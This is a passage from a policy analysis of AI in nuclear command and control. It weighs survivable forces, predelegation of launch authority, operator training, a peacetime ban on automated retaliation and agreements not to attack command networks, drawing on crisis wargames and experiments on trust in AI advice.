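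| Agreements not to attack NC3 | Fear of losing contact | Inferred, with indirect support from a crisis game |

The Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 exercise doesn't change this assessment. The institute asked participants which guardrails would reduce the risks. In one scenario, states had banned AI from recommending nuclear targets and the world was fairly stable, but the organisers had written that stability in.

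### Networks and forces that survive

A cabinet that trusts its command links has less reason to arrange for weapons to fire without them. The International Crisis Wargame provides only weak evidence that securing those links helps. All four quoted plans to hand over launch authority came from teams with a vulnerable network, but the published results don't show how many teams with a secure network wrote similar plans.

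Modernising a network may not make it safer. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, note that many older American systems are analogue and that upgrades will inevitably bring new weaknesses. Disconnecting a system from the internet isn't enough either, since the Stuxnet malware reached Iranian centrifuges that were offline. Wehsener and colleagues think it is probably wise to assume that an intruder is already inside. An order should therefore be able to travel by several different routes, so that one break-in can't stop it. The cabinet also has to believe the order will arrive, which is a reason to practise using the backup routes in peacetime.

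Leaders whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike have more time to decide whether to retaliate, so they have little need for a machine that fires within minutes. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans that call for prompt retaliation, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes a recent declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that asks for longer decision times. But no crisis game has compared teams that had survivable weapons with teams that didn't.

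Weapons that survive an attack are also of little use if orders can't reach them. If *s* is the chance that enough weapons survive and *c* is the chance that an order then reaches them, the chance of retaliation is *s* × *c*. With *s* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.5, that is about 48 percent. Raising *s* to 0.99 adds only about two percentage points, while raising *c* to 0.9 adds 38. A government in that position should spend on communications before buying more submarines.

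AI may make it harder to guarantee that nuclear forces would survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists warns that if a country uses AI to find and track other countries' nuclear forces, those countries could doubt that their forces would survive, and build more. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. American submarines, which are hard to find, are probably part of the reason. The officials also consider whether AI could make submarines easy to detect, which would weaken that advantage.

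### Officers in place of machines

Predelegation gives a cabinet much of what it wants from an automatic response. An officer can still retaliate if the capital is destroyed, and can also decide that the alarm is false. Players in the International Crisis Wargame thought of it themselves, so people under pressure may accept it. None of the promises in the table clearly forbids it, because the officer is human, though it might conflict with Britain's separate pledge of "human political control" at all times.

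From the Eisenhower to the Ford administration, American commanders held some authority to launch nuclear weapons for about twenty years, and there was no unauthorised launch. This is only weak evidence that delegating the authority was safe, because twenty years without such a launch would be more likely than not even if the chance of one were 3 percent a year. The commanders also never lost contact with the president during a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how they would have used the authority.

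If a government chooses predelegation, the conditions for launch matter a great deal. The wargame team that would have let officers launch after a cyberattack set the threshold much too low. A safer arrangement would require both a confirmed nuclear explosion and the loss of all contact, and would expire when the crisis ended. It could also require two officers at separate posts to agree. These precautions are sensible inferences, but no game has tested them, and they don't help a leader who distrusts the officers.

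### Training people and testing machines

Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably improve judgment. In the nine-country aircraft survey, people with some background in AI changed their answers more often than people with none, though not all of those changes were mistakes. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better, perhaps because they were better at recognising aircraft. That suggests teaching officers how to read the sensor data themselves as well as how the AI works.

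Wehsener and colleagues found in a tabletop exercise that players had more confidence in human advisers than in machines, the opposite of overtrust. Policymakers also knew too little about AI to say how they would evaluate such a system. The exercise can't settle whether familiarity with AI would help or whether leaders need an AI expert in the room, and Wehsener and colleagues leave that question open. Some of the players' distrust may have been reasonable, and familiarity might make them better judges of the machine or just make them stop asking questions.

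Testing the machine is necessary, but the results may not influence people as they should. The cadets relied more on an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests, although in the experiment it was no more accurate than the others. In the carrier game near Taiwan, neither a higher accuracy score nor better crew training measurably changed the teams' orders. Leaders probably need a single score less than they need to know what kinds of mistakes a system makes, such as whether it fails when half its sensors are gone.

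The evidence most clearly supports making people give their own answer before they see the machine's. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people working against a timer followed fewer of the AI's poor recommendations when they had to answer first. A warning centre could have an officer record a judgment from the raw data before the machine's assessment appears.

Answering before they heard the robot's answer did not stop participants in the drone experiments from reversing most of the identifications it contradicted. They had only a fading memory to rely on, so an officer who could look at the data again might reverse fewer. The officer also needs a minute or two to form a view, which is one more reason to want forces that can wait.

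### A ban made before the crisis

A government could decide in peacetime never to switch on automatic launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that countries should avoid using AI for automated retaliation because it is "highly risky". A ban would also remove the temptation to automate launch to make a threat believable.

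Leaders who sincerely agree to the ban in a quiet year may come to believe they should repeal it once a crisis starts. The formula for weighing a false launch against a failed retaliation shows why. In a quiet year, a cabinet might put the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000, the chance that its order to retaliate would fail at one half, and the machine's chance of a false launch at 1 in 1,000. Automation would then be the better choice only if a false launch were less than a twentieth as bad as a failed retaliation, which hardly anyone believes. In the invented crisis with a 30 percent chance of attack, automation would be the better choice even if a false launch were about 390 times as bad as a failed retaliation.

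A ban will be stronger if reversing it takes longer than a crisis lasts. A government that has built the system and promised to leave it off can switch it on in minutes, but one that has never connected its sensors to its launchers can't do so safely in an afternoon. Physical separation of the kind Kimball proposes would also help. A frightened cabinet might still improvise a connection, and an untested system would be worse than a tested one.

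A legal ban on automatic launch can be useful even if rivals can't verify it, because its main purpose is to protect a government from its own decision under pressure. Reiter's history suggests that leaders might accept such a ban, since states have rarely wanted to commit themselves to war in advance. No crisis game seems to have tested one. Organisers could tell half the teams that the law forbids automatic launch, let them repeal it by majority vote, and see how many do.

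### Agreements not to attack command networks

If countries left one another's NC3 alone, cabinets would have less reason to fear losing contact. The International Crisis Wargame gives this idea some indirect support. Every team that used nuclear weapons had a means of attacking the enemy's NC3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. An agreement that actually removed those means might therefore make nuclear use less likely, whether or not it changed how often cabinets delegate.

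The same game also suggests that an agreement would be hard to keep. Once the enemy had invaded, more than four in five of the teams that could attack its NC3 did so. None had promised not to, and a promise might have restrained some of them. But a cyberweapon is easy to hide and useless once the enemy has found it, so neither side could check that the other had given up its weapons.

A country might also break the agreement by accident. Kimball points out that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy that attacked the network to stop conventional air strikes might then cut a nuclear link without knowing it, and the American president would have to guess whether that was deliberate. Keeping the two networks separate would make an agreement easier to obey, and a government can do that on its own. Wehsener and colleagues also recommend better hotlines,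 which would let the attacker explain, though the president might not believe the explanation.
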